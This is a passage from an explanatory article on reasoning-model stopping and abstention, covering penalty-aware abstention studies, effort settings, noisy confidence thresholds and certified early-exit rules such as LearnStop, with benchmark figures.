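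Reasoning models also have trouble stopping on questions that nobody could answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that lacked a necessary fact or had no definite answer. The models identified missing information within about the first quarter of the trace but kept reasoning. The researchers trained four models with a reward that penalizes the share of the trace after that point. This cut traces by 44% on average and made the models abstain more reliably, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. An ordinary length penalty reduced that accuracy by 9 points.

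### Do models respond to stated stakes?

A user usually can't retrain the model, but can tell it how serious an error would be. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same in tests by stating the scoring rule in the question. They told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that abstaining would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which is equivalent to K = 0, 1, 3 or 9. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but not enough. At K = 3 and K = 9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

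In other experiments, models showed almost no response to the stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* covers 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. Even with a stated penalty of 100 for a wrong answer, they typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and also asked models how confident they were. Neither the stated confidence nor the share of questions answered changed much, even when the models were told to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

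A program can apply the rule for the models by withholding any answer whose stated confidence is below K/(1 + K). On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this improved the scores of all ten models that Wang and colleagues list, averaged over penalties of 10 and more. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode went from −0.61 to −0.03 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores were still negative, so every model would have done better by never answering. The likely reason is overconfidence. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89%, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points on average.

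A model may abstain often without weighing the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the required chance of being right from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points. Even when the prompt stated the probability that their answer was right, the models hardly responded to the threshold, averaging 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly).

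Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better on that last test, with 0.46 and 0.31, but a stricter threshold still raised their abstention on ordinary questions by only about 3 points. Most of Moon's models write no reasoning trace, so these results are about whether a model answers, not when it stops reasoning. The frontier models in the other studies are about a year old, and newer ones may respond better.

No published experiment seems to vary only the stated penalty for an error and measure how long the model reasons. Tsvilodub and colleagues came closest when they told three reasoning models of about 4 billion parameters that a task was very important. Reasoning traces grew by 160 tokens on answerable questions and by 293 on unanswerable ones, from typical lengths of about 1,050 and 1,250 tokens. But the researchers also asked for detailed reasoning in that prompt and named no penalty. In the comparison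 prompt, they told the models to answer as soon as possible, so the instructions about length could explain the whole difference.

The same researchers offered people more points for some questions than for others, and more points gave them a chance of a larger bonus. Participants took about 13% longer on the valuable questions than on ones with no stated value. To run a comparable test on models, one could ask the same question with K set to 0, 9 and 99, keep all other wording fixed, and compare the length and accuracy of the traces.

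### What an effort setting controls

Users of current flagship models can influence how long the model reasons through an effort setting. Claude Opus 5 has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. On Claude Fable 5.1, thinking is always on, and Anthropic tells users to control its depth with the effort setting. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to Claude models on Amazon's cloud service, describes the setting as "soft guidance" on how much to think. The guide lists no constraint on depth at the max level, which Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models support.

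In the stopping problem, choosing an effort level is like choosing λ, the penalty per token. Low effort corresponds to a high λ, and max effort to a λ near zero, so a higher level suits a user for whom errors have serious consequences. The comparison is loose because the documentation gives no numerical tradeoff between tokens and accuracy for any level, and the setting is soft guidance that doesn't fix how many tokens a given question will use.

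Higher effort also doesn't guarantee a better answer. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that max effort may bring diminishing returns and can lead to overthinking on simpler tasks. It also recommends an output limit starting at 64,000 tokens for the two highest effort levels, so the model has room to finish. For the older Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* reserves max effort for testing the model's limits and for demanding work where cost doesn't matter.

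*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes another case in which more thinking lowered accuracy, this time on questions about what characters in a story know or believe. Qwen3-8B scored 0.706 when a program ended its thinking after 1,500 tokens, higher than with full reasoning or none. But the best limit differed between models and benchmarks, and the researchers chose it after seeing the scores, so some of the advantage may be luck.

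The bigger gap is that an effort setting accounts for only one of K's two effects on the best decision. A higher K lowers the effective token price, which the effort setting can reflect, but it also raises the confidence needed to answer at all. A model at max effort may still give an answer that has a 60% chance of being right when the user would want it to abstain below 90%.

High-stakes questions often come with long documents, such as a patient's records, and *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that long surrounding text shortens reasoning. The researchers took two models' reasoning traces for olympiad problems surrounded by long text and added "Wait, let's check everything again" at the end. Both models recovered part of the lost accuracy. They gained more when the researchers also removed the long text, so a reminder to check doesn't fully undo the text's effect.

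### Passing a threshold by luck

An operator might try to enforce the 90% requirement by checking a confidence score during the trace and letting the model answer once the score passes 0.9. If the score were the true probability of being right given everything written so far, at least 90% of the answers given at that point would be right, no matter how often the operator checked the score.

Real scores are noisy. Suppose the true chance is 0.7 and each reading varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single reading passes 0.9 about 2.3% of the time, if the errors follow a normal distribution. With 20 independent readings, the chance that at least one passes is

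1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁰ ≈ 0.37

In 37% of such traces, the model therefore gives an answer that seems to meet the requirement but is right only 70% of the time. With 100 readings, the share of traces with such an answer rises to 90%. At K = 9, each of these answers has an expected payoff of −2.

Successive readings of one trace share most of their text, so their errors are partly the same and the real figure will be lower. An operator can also reduce the chance by reading the score less often, to about 11% with five readings. Requiring two passes in a row reduces it to about 1% with 20 independent readings, but this helps much less if errors persist between readings. Raising the threshold to 0.98 gives about 5%, but also rejects many answers that really are 90% likely to be right.

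Asking a model again after it abstains creates the same problem. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes this as a way to get more answers from the puzzle model trained with K = 1. With up to 64 attempts, stopping at the first answer, the share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and wrong or unusable answers grew from 3% to 7%. This is a good trade when errors do little harm, but at K = 9 the average payoff falls from about 0.51 to 0.30, because many of the abstentions were worth keeping.

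### Exits with a certified risk

A safer approach is to test the complete stopping procedure, with all its repeated readings, on questions with known answers. The test measures how often whole runs end badly, so the result already includes the effect of readings that passed by chance. *Thought calibration* (2025) is an early example for reasoning models. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) applies the test to a system that also adjusts itself during the trace.

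Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compare two kinds of stopping rule that go through the same test. One gives every question the same token limit. The other, LearnStop, forces an exit on a copy of the trace at up to 14 points and uses a small classifier to decide whether to stop. The classifier's inputs are the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence in the forced answer, how stable that answer has been, and how often words such as "wait" appear. The procedure has five steps:

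1. Collect questions like those the service will receive, record full traces and forced exits, and set some questions aside as a *calibration set* that plays no part in training.
2. Choose a limit on *lost* answers, such as 5% of all questions. An answer is lost if full reasoning gets the question right and the early exit gets it wrong.
3. List the candidate rules in order, from the most cautious to the most aggressive.
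4. Count each candidate's lost answers on the calibration set. Certify it if a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would do this well less than 5% of the time, and stop at the first candidate that fails.
5. Use the certified candidate with the lowest cost, or full reasoning if no candidate is cheaper.

With 100 calibration questions, a candidate stopping rule passes if it loses at most one. A rule with a true loss rate of 5% would pass only 3.7% of the time. Testing the candidates in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps the chance of certifying any bad rule below 5%, even with many candidates.

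Dong and colleagues used four open-weight models and five benchmarks, in 15 combinations. With a 5% limit on lost answers, LearnStop saved 22.7% of tokens on average and the fixed token limit saved 20.5%. These averages hide large differences:

| Benchmark and model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, LearnStop | Tokens saved, fixed limit | Tokens saved, LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 93.9% | 33.6% | 50.6% |
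| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 89.7% | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 62.3% | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 79.6% | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.0% | 80.0% | 16.5% | 8.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, much of the fixed limit's advantage comes from questions that the model gets wrong even with full reasoning. Cutting the reasoning short on these questions can't lose a right answer, and a fixed limit does so whenever the reasoning is long.

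The better method also depends on how many lost answers the operator allows. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better method changed at least once as this allowance rose from 5% to 20%. On GPQA Diamond with Qwen3-32B, LearnStop was 14.6 points ahead at 5% but as much as 3.6 points behind at a higher allowance. Its advantage disappears if the operator must pay the ordinary input price to resend the trace at every forced exit. At that price, LearnStop saved nothing on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, while the fixed limit still saved 23.6%.

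A certified stopping rule can still lose more through wrong answers than it gains by saving tokens. On GSM8K, LearnStop saved Qwen3-32B about 475 tokens per question, a gain of 0.005 at λ = 10⁻⁵, but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, a loss of 0.029 even with no extra penalty for errors. At K = 9 the loss is 0.29, and the tokens saved would justify losing only about one answer in 2,000. Certifying a limit that strict takes about 6,000 calibration questions without a single loss, compared with 59 for a limit of 5%.

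### What the guarantee leaves open

A limit on lost answers covers only the errors that full reasoning would have avoided. Qwen3-8B's full reasoning is wrong on 24% of MMLU-Pro questions, and an early exit can be wrong on all of those without losing an answer. LearnStop's classifier even learns to treat stopping on them as safe. When errors could do serious harm, the operator also needs a limit on the share of wrong answers among those the model gives, and a way for the model to abstain. Some correct early answers will also have a weaker written justification, which matters if a doctor or engineer has to check them.

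*Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses one threshold to stop when the model is confident and adds another to give up when its confidence isn't rising enough. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar pair of thresholds on problems from the AMC, an American school competition. In that paper, a model trained to give better-calibrated confidence during its trace met similar accuracy targets with fewer tokens than models trained in other ways. Giving up can let a service abstain from hopeless questions with little computation, provided it withholds the answer when the model stops for this reason.

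The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose 3% of a medical service's questions concern a rare disease, and early exits lose every one of them but only 1% of the rest. The overall loss is just under 4%, so the rule meets a 5% limit despite losing every question about the disease. To certify a 5% limit for this group separately, the operator needs at least 59 questions about the disease, which requires collecting about 2,000 questions overall at the natural rate. Until then, it is safer to let the model reason to the end on questions it can recognize as rare and to have a person check the answers.

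The guarantee applies only when new questions come from the same source as the calibration set, so it doesn't cover unfamiliar ones. Dong and colleagues tested this by certifying a rule on one benchmark and using it on another, in 44 pairings. LearnStop and the fixed token limit both exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of them. When they moved Qwen3-8B's rules from GSM8K to the harder MATH-500, the fixed limit lost 22.6% of answers and LearnStop 21.6%. Nearly all the failures came from moving a rule to questions that need longer traces, as happens when a service set up for routine cases starts to receive difficult ones.

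Repeating the certification on the new benchmark brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairings. But an operator has to notice the change first, and can't do so from the answers users see, because nobody knows what the model would have said with more time. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits, in which the model also reasons to the end on a sample of questions with known answers.
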